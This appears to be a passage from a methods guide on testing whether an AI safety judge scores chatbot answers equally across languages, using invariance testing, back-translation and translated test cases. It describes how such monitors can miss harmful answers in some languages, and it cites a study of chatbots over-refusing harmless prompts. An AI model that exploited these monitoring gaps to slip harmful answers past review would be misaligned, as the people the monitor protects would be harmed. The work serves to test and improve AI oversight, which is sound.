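Cong and colleagues counted a rating task as hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for language models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Judging coherence was hard for language models in 35% of cases and for people in 57%. Simple features such as length and the number of digits helped modestly in predicting which cases were easy for people but hard for language models.

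The study did not compare languages, but a safety tester could calculate each case's residual hardness in English and Swahili and give bilingual readers the pairs with the largest differences. Some of these pairs would probably contain translation errors, and others might contain expressions that the judges misunderstand. Cong and colleagues caution that a large residual can also mean that raters disagree or that the model fits poorly, so the readers should also see some pairs with small differences, without knowing which are which.

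## Multi-group invariance testing of a judge's rubric

Multi-group invariance testing tests whether every criterion in a rubric tracks harm equally well in every language, which the many-facet Rasch model assumes. The tester fits a model to all of the criteria in each language and checks which parts of the model the languages share. Survey researchers use the same method to find out whether a questionnaire works the same way in different countries.

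### The factor model

Factor analysis explains the correlations between several scores by a latent quantity, or factor, that influences all of them. For a judge's rubric, the model for each criterion is

score = intercept + loading × latent harm + error

The intercept is the average score when latent harm is zero. The loading is how much the score rises when latent harm rises by one unit, like the slope in the earlier formulas. The error covers everything else that affects the score, including random variation and features of an answer that matter to only one criterion.

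Suppose a judge scores answers about paracetamol from 0 (no fault) to 4 (serious fault) on each of the four criteria from the dosage policy. Latent harm has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each criterion has an intercept of 1.5, a loading of 0.8 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.6. An answer one unit more harmful than average then has an expected score of 2.3 on each criterion.

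The tester estimates these numbers from the averages, variances and covariances of the scores. Four criteria have ten variances and covariances, and the model uses eight numbers to explain them, which leaves two checks on whether it fits, while three criteria leave no checks. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) had this problem with three European survey questions on trust in other people and three on trust in political institutions, and combined all six in a two-factor model so that its fit could be tested.

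### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps and hold more of the model equal at each one.

| Level | Equal in every language | What the tester can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria reflect which factor | The structure of the rubric only |
| Metric | The above and the loadings | How strongly latent harm relates to other things, such as an answer's length |
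| Scalar | The above and the intercepts | Average latent harm and average scores |
| Strict | The above and the size of the errors | The share of equally harmful cases above a cut-off |

If the four criteria reflect one factor in English but two in Swahili, configural invariance fails and scores in the two languages can't be compared on a common scale. Even in one language, a rubric's factor structure may differ from the intended one. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.74 among five criteria meant to be distinct. It suggests that they reflect two or three factors but leaves a formal factor analysis for later.

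Metric invariance fails if a criterion's scores rise less with harm in one language than in another. If a criterion had a loading of 0.8 in English but 0.4 in Swahili, answers of average harm would get the same score in both languages, but answers two units above average would score 0.8 points lower in Swahili.

Some evidence suggests that loadings are less stable across languages than thresholds. Dhar and colleagues ranked their translated mathematics problems by difficulty and by discrimination, the equivalent of a loading, in each of 11 languages. They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages about 0.09 if they are unrelated. W was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language, so noise probably doesn't explain the gap. But these were models answering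 questions, and a judge's criteria may be more stable.

### How a failure changes verdicts

Suppose the judge flags an answer as unsafe when its average score on the four criteria is at least 2.5. In Swahili, the intercept for "ignores the child's age" is 1.1 instead of 1.5, and everything else is the same. This 0.4 drop lowers the average by 0.1 at every level of harm.

| Latent harm | Expected average, English | Expected average, Swahili | Expected verdicts |
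|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.80 | Safe in both |
| 1.2 | 2.46 | 2.36 | Safe in both |
| 1.3 | 2.54 | 2.44 | Unsafe in English, safe in Swahili |
| 1.4 | 2.62 | 2.52 | Unsafe in both |
| 2.0 | 3.10 | 3.00 | Unsafe in both |

The expected verdict changes only for answers with latent harm between 1.25 and 1.375. With the errors included, the judge flags 12.1% of answers in English and 9.9% in Swahili, nearly a fifth fewer.

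Real scores are whole numbers, so an intercept 0.4 lower could mean that the judge takes one point off this criterion in 40% of Swahili answers. Each lost point lowers an answer's average by 0.25. If nothing else varied, the verdict could change only for answers that average exactly 2.5 in English, and it would change for about 40% of them.

Averaging scores across the criteria hides much of the shift. If the policy were instead to flag any answer that scores at least 2.5 on "ignores the child's age", the judge would flag 15.9% of answers in English and 8.1% in Swahili.

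Verdicts can also change when scalar invariance holds. Suppose the intercepts are equal but the errors are twice as large in Swahili as in English. The average scores are the same in both languages, yet the judge flags 15.9% of Swahili answers and 12.1% of English ones. All of the net increase comes from answers whose latent harm is below the cut-off.

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, examines what this means for comparing individuals. If two people from different groups have the same test score, scalar invariance doesn't guarantee that they have the same expected ability. For that, the groups also need the same average ability and the same omega, the squared correlation between the total score and the latent quantity. With a case in place of the person, Sočan's result is

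expected harm = average harm × (1 − omega) + omega × scaled score

The scaled score is the level of harm at which the model predicts the observed score. In the example with larger Swahili errors, omega is 0.88 in English and 0.64 in Swahili. An answer with an average score of 2.5 has a scaled score of 1.25, so its expected harm is 1.10 in English and 0.80 in Swahili. If Swahili messages are also half a unit milder on average, the expected harm in Swahili falls to 0.62. A reviewer who treats equal scores as equally serious would overestimate the harm of the Swahili answers.

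Sočan notes that Meredith, whose 1993 paper is a standard reference on invariance, considered strict invariance essential for comparing individuals because unequal errors change who passes a selection test. A monitor that flags messages above a cut-off selects in a similar way.

### Yes/no and graded scores

The model for whole-number scores assumes a continuous response behind each score, equal to loading × latent harm + error, and a set of thresholds. The score depends on how many thresholds the response passes. A scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, and a yes/no criterion has one. Thresholds replace intercepts, so scalar invariance means equal loadings and thresholds.

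On a whole-number scale, the size of the errors affects average scores as well as flag rates. Suppose a yes/no criterion has a loading of 1 and a threshold of 1 in both languages, but the error has a standard deviation of 1 in English and 2 in Swahili. For an answer with a latent harm of 0, the judge outputs "yes" 16% of the time in English and 31% in Swahili. Comparing average scores on these scales therefore requires strict invariance.

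With yes/no scores, doubling the error has exactly the same effect on verdicts as halving both the loading and the threshold. The data look the same in either case, so the tester has to assume equal errors for some criteria before comparing average latent harm. Scores with three or more categories provide enough information to estimate the errors separately, which is a reason to prefer graded criteria if the judge uses the categories sensibly.

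### Comparing the fit of the models

At each step, the tester checks whether holding more numbers equal across languages makes the model fit noticeably worse. Chi-square measures the misfit, and its increase from one step to the next has a known distribution if the added constraints are true. In the worked example with the lower Swahili intercept, with 500 unrelated answers in each language, chi-square would rise by about 80 at the scalar step. The 5% limit is 7.8, so the tester would reject scalar invariance.

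In a large sample, trivial differences also exceed the limit. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) tested a six-question survey for invariance between 4,649 boys and 4,842 girls. Adding four constraints at the scalar step raised chi-square by 146 but barely changed other measures of fit.

Most researchers therefore also use two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the criteria are unrelated, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom (df), the number of checks on the model:

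CFI = 1 − (chi-square − df) / (baseline chi-square − baseline df)

RMSEA = √(number of languages × (chi-square − df) / (df × number of cases))

A perfect fit gives a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0. The usual limits come from simulation studies by Cheung and Rensvold in 2002 and Chen in 2007. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* summarises Chen's rule for samples above 300, which is that invariance fails if CFI drops by more than 0.01 and a second index confirms it, for example if RMSEA rises by more than 0.015.

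These limits do not measure how many verdicts change. In the worked example, CFI would fall by about 0.04, well past the limit. But if the Swahili intercept were only 0.15 lower, CFI would fall by about 0.006 and the rubric would pass at any sample size. If that criterion alone decided the verdict, the flag rate would still drop from 15.9% to 12.5%.

Researchers also apply the limits differently. In *Numeracy and COVID-19*, a survey in several countries, the scalar step lowered CFI by 0.009 and raised RMSEA by 0.015, which passes Chen's rule. *Measurement Invariance of Screening Measures of Anxiety, Depression, and Level of Functioning*, which tested health questionnaires in four languages, allowed RMSEA to rise by only 0.01 when chi-square was significant. The numeracy results would have failed that standard.

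The outcome can also depend on the choice of factors. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed support for military AI in nine countries. At the scalar step, CFI fell by 0.015 with one factor for all military uses, but by 0.009, just within the limit, with separate factors for lethal and non-lethal uses. A safety tester should therefore choose the factors, indices and limits before looking at the results, and report the estimated differences in intercepts along with the indices.

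### When full invariance fails

Full scalar invariance is rare when there are many groups. Testers commonly respond by freeing the loadings or intercepts that differ and holding the others equal, which is called partial invariance. The criteria held equal serve as anchors. In the worked example, holding all four intercepts equal would wrongly make the Swahili answers appear 0.125 units milder on average. Freeing the fourth criterion's intercept would correct the estimated difference to zero.

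*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) cites a 1989 paper by Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén for the principle that partial scalar invariance is enough to compare latent averages. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) gives two equal intercepts per factor as a common minimum. That minimum can be too weak for a rubric with four criteria. If two intercepts are 0.4 lower in Swahili and two are unchanged, either pair could serve as the anchors. Using the unchanged pair implies that the answers are equally harmful, while using the lower pair implies that the Swahili answers are half a unit milder. Both models fit equally well.

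Rasch researchers are wary of such repairs. Sachdeva and Boudol treat a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the concept, not as a reason to adjust the model. Another, practical objection is that freeing an intercept doesn't change the verdicts users get from a safety judge. It corrects the tester's estimate of latent harm, but the judge still compares its raw scores with the cut-off.

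Partial invariance becomes laborious with many languages because the tester has to decide which loadings and intercepts to let differ in each one. The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, automates much of this work. It starts with separate loadings and intercepts for every language. It then sets the average and spread of latent harm in each language so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across languages and only a few are very different.

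Asparouhov and Muthén first suggested that comparisons are usually valid if up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later accepted higher shares. A count like this can be misleading for a judge. Four criteria in ten languages have 80 loadings and intercepts, so the 20% limit allows 16 to differ, which is enough to include every loading and intercept in Swahili and Javanese.

Bratt applied the alignment method to 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. In separate models for trust in other people and political trust, less than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differed across countries for trust in other people, and 20 to 41% did for political trust. Even among the 12 countries that took part in every round, the set of loadings and intercepts that differed changed substantially from round to round. A tester who finds that one criterion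 works differently in Swahili should therefore repeat the test on new cases before rewriting the criterion.

Approximate Bayesian invariance allows small differences everywhere. As *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains, partial invariance sets small differences to exactly zero and leaves large ones free. The Bayesian method instead gives each difference a prior, an expectation that the data can override. If the prior for a difference in intercepts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester expects about 95% of differences to fall between -0.2 and 0.2, so the shift of 0.4 in the worked example would stand out.

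Alignment works best when most criteria behave alike and a few differ a lot, while the Bayesian method suits many small differences in both directions. With only four or five criteria, the data can rarely show which pattern holds, so running both methods is sensible. If they rank the languages differently, the tester shouldn't rely on either ranking.

### Adapting the tests to a judge

Standard multi-group models assume that the groups contain different people, but an answer and its translation form a pair. A repeated-measures model puts all eight scores for a case, four in each language, into one analysis. It has one factor for harm in English and one for harm in Swahili, and the two can correlate. The two errors for each criterion can also correlate, since an unusual feature of an answer will usually appear in both versions. As before, the tester holds the loadings equal across the two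 versions first, then the intercepts, then the error variances.

As in DIF analysis, pairing makes the estimates more precise. In the worked example, 100 pairs measure the difference between a criterion's average scores at least as precisely as about 280 unrelated answers in each language.

As with the Rasch model, the tester needs translated copies to detect leniency across the whole rubric. In the factor model, the tester sets average harm to the same value in both languages, so general leniency in Swahili appears as lower intercepts.

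Halo can make a single factor fit well even if the judge hardly distinguishes between the criteria. If the halo is stronger in Swahili, the loadings will differ between languages. For this reason, the judges in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) score one criterion at a time. A safety tester should do the same, unless the deployed judge scores all the criteria together, in which case the test has to include the halo.

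A habit of giving high scores can also look like a factor. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. In people, scores on statements worded in one direction correlate negatively with scores on the reversed statements, from −0.69 to −0.82. For the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, which means they tended to agree with both. All four criteria in the paracetamol rubric record faults, so the same habit would raise every score and look like latent harm. The tester can check for this by adding a criterion for something good, such as telling the parent to see a health worker, and seeing whether its scores fall as the others rise.

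Near-constant scores cause a different problem. If the judge gives every Swahili answer a 0 on some criterion, the score has no variance and the tester can't estimate its loading. The safety data that Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected from six judges would cause this problem on several criteria, since some judges gave nearly every answer the same verdict. A milder version occurs when no Swahili answer gets a 4, because the tester then can't estimate the highest threshold. Merging the top two categories in both languages solves this, but adding harmful cases is better because it also improves every other estimate.

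### Applications to language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to test an AI judge's rubric for multi-group invariance across languages. Existing work mostly tests models as if they were people. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews that research and notes that discussions of invariance and differential item functioning mainly concern using models to test humans. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems human tests, recommends factor analysis to check whether such tests work the same way for models and people.

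*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) could not establish even configural invariance. No model of human personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably, so there was no fitting model to compare across groups. A judge's rubric could fail in the same way.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran the full sequence of tests on simulated survey respondents, using language models that answered as men and women. CFI fell by 0.001 at the metric step and by 0.021 at the scalar step, the latter twice the usual limit. The paper reports only limited evidence for scalar invariance but still treats its hypothesis of invariance as supported. A safety tester should be stricter, because the intercepts tested at the scalar step determine whether average scores are comparable.

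Comparisons of raw scores across languages are more common. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models psychological questionnaires in several languages and compared the scores with those in English. The largest average difference was 20.2%, for one Arabic scale. Without an invariance test, it is unclear whether these differences reflect the models' answers in general or the translation of particular questions.

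*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports something closer to an intercept shift in a judge. It used HealthBench, which tests health advice against rubrics written in English. In exploratory checks, Spanish answers often scored lower than English answers to the same Spanish prompts, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' average grade. The average doesn't show whether scores changed on all the criteria or only a few. The researchers restricted their evaluation to English, but an invariance test on translated copies could have shown which criteria were affected.

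### Whether comparisons require invariance

Survey researchers disagree about whether they need scalar invariance to compare groups. Meuleman and colleagues defend the requirement in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). Their opponents propose instead to check whether a score relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable.

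The requirement is reasonable because a safety judge with the lower Swahili intercept from the worked example will make a chatbot look safer in Swahili. Grading more answers won't remove the error.

However, passing the tests does not guarantee comparable scores. In the survey's tenth round, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires, which probably lowered reported trust. Bratt used this difference to show that measurement can be invariant without being equivalent. If a change in method lowers all the answers together, it appears in the model as a real fall in trust. A judge that is more lenient on every Swahili criterion would pass the tests for the same reason, unless the tester uses translated copies of the same texts and sets average harm to be equal across languages.

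*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues against the requirement on the grounds that invariance often fails simply because groups have different averages on a scale with fixed ends. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023), a reply to critics, offers a mathematical proof. With a yes/no criterion, for example, the variance is 0.25 if half the answers get a "yes", but only about 0.05 if 5% do. There is then less variation for a factor to explain, so the loading falls even if the judge applies the criterion in the same way.

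This is a serious problem for tests on live messages, where harmful content may be much more common in one language than in another. It matters less for translated copies, since their average harm should be equal. The model with thresholds also accounts for the ends of the scale better than the model with intercepts.

Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, also objects to judging a measure mainly by how well its items fit together. On this view, a measure strongly linked to what it should predict is useful even if the factor model fails. Welzel has a stake in the question because, according to *GYROval*, Welzel's own index of emancipative values fails scalar invariance across countries.

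For a judge, the equivalent evidence would be a strong correlation with bilingual people's ratings of harm. That evidence is valuable, but the essay audit showed that judges can correlate similarly with human marks and still differ greatly in strictness. In their commentary *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) take a middle position that fits this case. They agree with Welzel that researchers should not apply a single tool narrowly. The tester can detect a difference in strictness by comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings directly, as well as correlating them.

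Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over many people removes most measurement problems. Bratt's results partly support this. In every round, simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores from the alignment method. The simple averages had confidence intervals that were too narrow, but they were good enough for a descriptive ranking of countries by trust.

Even small measurement differences matter for a safety judge, because translated copies of a message should not differ in harm at all. Such differences barely affect a ranking of European countries by how much people trust each other, since the countries vary a great deal. A monitor also acts on individual messages, where errors in other verdicts can't cancel out a wrong one.

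## Back-translation and other checks that two versions mean the same

Most of the tests described so far rely on translations that deserve the same verdict as the originals, so the tester has to check the translations before blaming the judge for different verdicts. Back-translation is the best-known check, but survey researchers have found that it misses many errors.

### How back-translation works

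In back-translation, one bilingual person translates a text into another language, and someone else, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The researcher compares the two versions in the original language, so they don't need to read the translation. A researcher who knows no Swahili could send out "Give no more than four doses a day", get back "Give at least four doses a day", and know that something had gone wrong.

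The method owes its popularity to Brislin, in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970). Brislin asked 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who spoke ten languages between them, to translate or back-translate six essays. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, describes the five tests that Brislin used to decide whether two versions were equivalent:

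1. Readers compare the original with the back-translation and note differences in meaning.
2. Bilingual readers compare the original with the translation.
3. People answer questions about the content of the translation or the back-translation.
4. People follow translated instructions, such as how to make a picture from coloured paper.
5. Bilingual people answer a questionnaire in one language, the other, or half in each, and the researcher compares their answers.

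Most people who use back-translation today rely on comparing the original with the back-translation. Brislin considered the tests with instructions and questionnaires the ultimate ones, because they show whether people respond to both versions the same way. Brislin's own questionnaire needed three rounds of translation and over 200 hours of work. After the second round, ten Chamorro speakers tried a recorded version, which led to further changes.

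### What a matching back-translation can hide

Brislin recognised that a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is bad. One reason is that both translators may follow the same mistaken convention. Suppose an English prompt asks how to sell drugs near a school, and the translator writes *dawa*, the Swahili word for medicine, instead of *dawa za kulevya*, narcotics. A back-translator who also pairs *dawa* with "drugs" will reproduce the original English, but the Swahili prompt asks about selling medicine, so a judge that calls it safe may well be right. Using the same machine translation system in both directions makes this error more likely.

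A good back-translator can also repair a bad translation. If a clumsy Swahili sentence tells a parent to see a pharmacist when the fever "finishes", the back-translator may realise what the writer meant and put "continues".

Finally, a translation that copies English grammar is easy to turn back into English but may sound strange to Swahili speakers. A translation can also keep the meaning of the words but change their force or tone. An instruction to see a pharmacist might become a polite suggestion in Swahili, and the back-translator might turn it into an instruction again, hiding the change.

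*Evaluating Language Translations* (Sinaiko and Brislin, 1973) compared back-translation with tests of what people could do with a translation, using Vietnamese translations of an American helicopter manual. Back-translation had some value, since it ranked three translations in the same order as a Vietnamese linguist and a comprehension test did. Readers of the three translations averaged 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6 out of 10 on the comprehension test.

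They also asked three-man crews to adjust part of a helicopter engine in 12 steps. Two translators and a linguist had worked together on the best translation, while a commercial translator had worked alone on the worst.

| Crew and manual | Steps without error | Steps with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese, team translation | 73% | 6% |
| Vietnamese, freelance translation | 40% | 4% |
| Vietnamese, commercial translation | 11% | 37% |
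| Vietnamese, English original | 41% | 21% |
| American, English original | 73% | 0% |

Two bilingual readers, one of them an expert in helicopter maintenance, called a commercial translation "pretty good", but Vietnamese crews did better with the English manual than with that translation. Many of the airmen who used the best translation disliked it, although they performed almost as well as the Americans. A safety tester should therefore be cautious about approving a translation based only on reading it, even if bilingual people have compared it directly with the original.

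More recent evidence is also unfavourable to back-translation. Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) re-examined the back-translations from a 2012 European survey. People who compared the same pairs of texts found different problems. Checks of the actual translations by native speakers showed that back-translation had raised a number of false alarms and missed many real problems.

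Coulthard argues that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. In one trial, back-translation found no problems beyond those two expert translators had already discussed, and it missed many of those. But a second trial, without back-translation, produced an unacceptable translation because one of the translators was not expert or professional enough. Testers often can't tell in advance how good a translator is, especially in a language they don't read, so the second trial is a good reason to keep some independent check.

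Back-translation is an easy way to find missing sentences, wrong numbers and reversed instructions in a translated safety test. Any difference from the original is a reason to ask a bilingual reader, but finding none is only weak evidence that the translation is right.

### Team translation and adaptation

Guidelines for cross-cultural surveys by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) list back-translation among procedures they no longer recommend. They argue that it's better to spend the effort on producing a good translation and examining it directly. Their preferred method is called TRAPD, after its five parts:

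- **Translation:** at least two translators work independently.
- **Review:** the translators and subject experts go through the versions together and improve them.
- **Adjudication:** someone with authority decides whether the result is ready.
- **Pretesting:** people from the target population try it.
- **Documentation:** the team records problems and decisions at every step.

Pretesting matters because a translation can be correct but hard to understand. In one European survey, a translator translated "herbal remedies" as a technical term equivalent to "phytotherapy". An independent assessor approved it, but most people probably wouldn't have understood it. Differences in scale labels are also easy to miss. Inconsistent translations of "fair" changed how people in different countries rated their health, and a rubric grade such as "minor fault" could cause the same problem.

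The full procedure is expensive for thousands of test cases. To save money, Mohler and colleagues suggest assigning passages to translators in rotation, with some overlap so that reviewers can compare their work. Another option is to machine-translate the cases and have a team check a random sample, plus every case on which the judge changed its verdict. The random sample is necessary because translation errors can also hide a difference in how the judge treats the two languages. For example, if the judge is too lenient in Swahili but the translator made a case harsher, the two errors may cancel out and leave the verdict unchanged.

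Under the International Test Commission's guidelines for translating and adapting tests, developers check the wording and also collect pilot data and statistical evidence that the items work alike in each language. For a judge, the statistical evidence would come from DIF analysis and invariance testing. These methods miss a shift that affects every item, so they can't replace a check of the translation.

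Sometimes an accurate translation isn't enough. *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) distinguishes four kinds of equivalence, which apply to the paracetamol case as follows:

| Kind | What should match | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | The meaning of the words | "Dose" becomes "tablet", although the child takes syrup |
| Idiomatic | The sense of set phrases | A literal version of "keep an eye on him" confuses the reader |
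| Experiential | How familiar the situation is | The answer recommends a telephone service that doesn't exist locally |
| Conceptual | The underlying idea | The nearest word for "pharmacist" includes untrained medicine sellers |

Adaptation means changing the content to solve such problems, for example by replacing the telephone service with a local clinic. This can make the case more realistic, but it can also change how harmful the answer is. If the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, the advice is worse than the original. Bilingual people should therefore label both versions again, without knowing the original's first label.

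### Matched cases without translation

Testers can avoid translation by asking native speakers of each language to write cases from the same specification, such as "a parent asks about a dose for a young child, and the answer mentions a pharmacist only in passing". The writers can then use natural wording and realistic situations. But the English cases don't have exact counterparts, so testers can't count how often the verdict changes between languages. To compare how strict the judge is in each language, people then have to rate how harmful the cases are in both.

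In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had language models write the texts instead. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, which are related languages. The instructions specified the same range of industries, problems and conversation lengths in each language. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 conversations per model in each language for grammar, readability, fluency and coherence.

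Chung and Freienthal used Kendall's tau to compare how the judge ranked the six models in each language. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They report high agreement on grammar, readability and fluency but almost none on coherence, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian. They conclude that judges can't reliably assess coherence in a new language without calibration.

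The published average scores don't support the result for coherence. Ranking the models by these averages gives nearly the same order in all three languages. Any two languages differ on the order of at most one pair of models, which implies a tau of at least 0.8. The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the Finnish and Hungarian rankings match. The averages do show unstable rankings on another task, in which the judge had to infer settings such as the industry and the customer's problem from the conversation.

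Even a real change in ranking would be hard to interpret, because a model may write better in Finnish than in Estonian. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge this possibility, although they think the judge is the more likely cause. Estonian readers also complained that the generated texts contained stiff phrases that seemed translated from English. Matched generation can produce many texts with little effort, but fluent speakers still have to check that the texts are comparable.

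### Five versions of the same case

A tester who does use translated copies can partly separate translation errors from a judge's difficulty with a language by comparing five conditions:

1. The judge reads the original English case.
2. It reads the identical case again.
3. It reads an English paraphrase that reviewers have certified as equivalent.
4. It reads a Swahili translation.
5. It reads an English back-translation of the Swahili.

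Suppose a judge is tested on 100 cases, and its verdict differs from the original verdict in 3 reruns, 5 paraphrases, 14 Swahili translations and 7 back-translations. Paraphrasing changed only two more verdicts than rerunning did, so the judge isn't very sensitive to wording in English. The back-translations contain any changes in meaning that remain after translation into Swahili and back, yet they changed only half as many verdicts as the Swahili translations. This suggests that much of the effect comes from how the judge handles Swahili, and a smaller part from changes in meaning.

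Other results would point elsewhere:

| Rerun | Paraphrase | Translation | Back-translation | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 7 | The judge reads Swahili differently, and the translation may also have changed some meanings |
| 3 | 5 | 14 | 13 | The translation into Swahili changed the meaning |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | 13 | The judge is sensitive to wording in any language |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 | The translation back into English introduced errors |

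Subtraction gives only a rough split of the 14 changes into 3 from noise, 4 from translation and 7 from language. The split is rough because the back-translator may have repaired errors in the Swahili, which would make the translation look better than it was, or added errors that the Swahili copy never had.

The rates at which different causes change verdicts also can't simply be added. If two independent causes each reverse 7% of verdicts, together they change 13%, not 14%, because some verdicts flip twice, back to the original. In practice the causes aren't independent, since the same borderline cases tend to flip whatever the cause.

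It is more informative to see which verdicts changed:

| | Back-translation changed the verdict | Back-translation did not |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili copy changed the verdict | 4 | 10 |
| Swahili copy did not | 3 | 83 |

In ten cases, the verdict changed in Swahili and returned to the original in the back-translation. These are the best candidates for a language effect, though some could be noise or translation errors that the back-translator corrected. In four cases, the verdict changed in Swahili and stayed changed in the back-translation, which suggests that the translation altered the meaning or that the case was borderline. In the remaining three, the verdict changed only in the back-translation, so the translation back into English may be at fault. Bilingual readers should examine all 17, mixed with some unchanged cases.

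A sample of 100 is also small. If translations and back-translations were equally likely to change a verdict, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur about 9% of the time. With 400 cases and the same proportions, the split would be 40 to 12, and that probability would be well under 0.1%.

### Judging answers again in English

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used part of this design in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, published in August. They measured how much helpfulness chatbots lose through safety training, using harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. GPT-5-mini served as the judge, comparing each chatbot's answer with one from a version altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They measured the loss as the rate at which the judge preferred the altered version, and it was generally higher outside English.

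Yoon and colleagues first used automatic quality estimates to check whether bad translations caused the difference. On one measure, CometKiwi, scores ranged from 0.77 for Chinese to 0.83 for Korean. They argue that this 0.06 gap is far smaller than the gap in safety cost, so translation quality is an unlikely explanation. That argument is weak because the two gaps are on different scales, and nobody knows how much a 0.06 drop in CometKiwi should change a verdict.

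Ratings by native speakers are better evidence. The speakers rated how well GPT-4o's translation preserved the meaning of 50 prompts in each of two languages. The averages were 4.76 out of 5 in Korean and 4.78 in Chinese, so the gap in automatic scores between those languages didn't correspond to a difference that readers noticed. These ratings are higher than the 2016 advice against machine translation would suggest. But the study has no such ratings for Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese, and both rated languages have plenty of digital text.

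Yoon and colleagues also translated chatbot answers from Chinese, Korean and Thai into English and had GPT-5-mini repeat 2,700 comparisons. The safety-trained chatbot's average win rate fell only from 0.587 to 0.581, and the shift was at most 0.07 for any combination of language, chatbot and set of prompts. This supports their conclusion that judging in the original language didn't cause the overall difference in safety cost.

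Individual scores were less stable than the averages. The correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.78, so roughly 40% of the variation in one set was unrelated to the other. The published check doesn't include reruns of the same text, which would show how much of this was noise. Stable averages are enough for comparing languages, but monitoring also requires stable individual scores.

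The check also provides little evidence about how strict the judge is. The judge compared two answers in the same language, so if it had been equally generous to every Thai answer, the generosity would have cancelled out. It would not cancel out for a safety judge that assesses one answer at a time. A tester could use the same method for safety verdicts, but would need to report changes in both the average and the individual verdicts.

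### Translating only part of a request

Most tests translate a whole case, which makes it hard to tell which part affected the result. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (October 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues divided harmful requests into what the user wants the chatbot to do ("write a script") and the harmful content ("exploit vulnerabilities"). They put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions of each request, and left the connecting words in English. Their analysis covered 190 requests and four chatbots.

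In the main analysis of two chatbots, translating the instruction led to about 5 percentage points more refusals than translating the harmful content in three of four comparisons. The fourth showed almost no difference. None of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In a later exploratory analysis, Mistral Small 4 showed a larger difference of 13.7 points in Spanish, which remained significant after correction.

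In a pilot with one chatbot, replacing Claude Haiku 5.5 with Qwen3.8 Flash as the judge raised the share of answers labelled unsafe from 6.4% to 17.4%. The estimated effect of translating the harmful content changed much less. It was 11.5 points with one judge and 9.9 with the other, when a request counted as unsafe if either of two answers was unsafe.

A judge's general strictness affects both versions, so subtracting one version's rate from the other's removes much of it. This works only if the judge is equally strict on both, which may not be true when the answers are in different languages.

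The study also shows why automatic checks of meaning need to be tested. Zhou, Yao and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that had lost their original intent. The model rejected 24 English prompts that were identical to their originals. All 24 were about copyright, and no copyright requests remained in the final analysis. A tester should therefore include untranslated copies in any such check to measure false alarms, and copies with deliberate errors to measure missed errors.

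They also compared the original English with its back-translation by counting matching strings of letters, but used the score only as a diagnostic. Such a score can be badly misleading for a safety rule. On their measure, "must recommend a dose" scores 0.91 against "must not recommend a dose", while "is prohibited from recommending a dose" scores below 0.7 even though it means the same as "must not recommend a dose".

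### Translating the policy

A translation error matters more in the policy than in a single case, because it can affect every verdict instead of one. The policy is also short, so a full team translation costs little compared with translating thousands of cases.

Suppose the dosage policy has four clauses. The table shows how each could change in Swahili, and a case that would reveal the change.

| English clause | Possible error in Swahili | Test case | Correct verdict | Verdict under the error |
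|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot "must not recommend a dose" for a particular person | *Si lazima*, a word-for-word negation of "must", means "does not have to" | Names a dose, with no referral | Unsafe | Safe |
| "unless it tells the person to check with a health worker" | *Daktari* means only a doctor | Names a dose and tells the parent to ask a pharmacist | Safe | Unsafe |
| It "should avoid" naming brands, but this alone is not a violation | *Ni marufuku* ("it is forbidden") turns advice into a ban | Names a brand but no dose | Safe | Unsafe |
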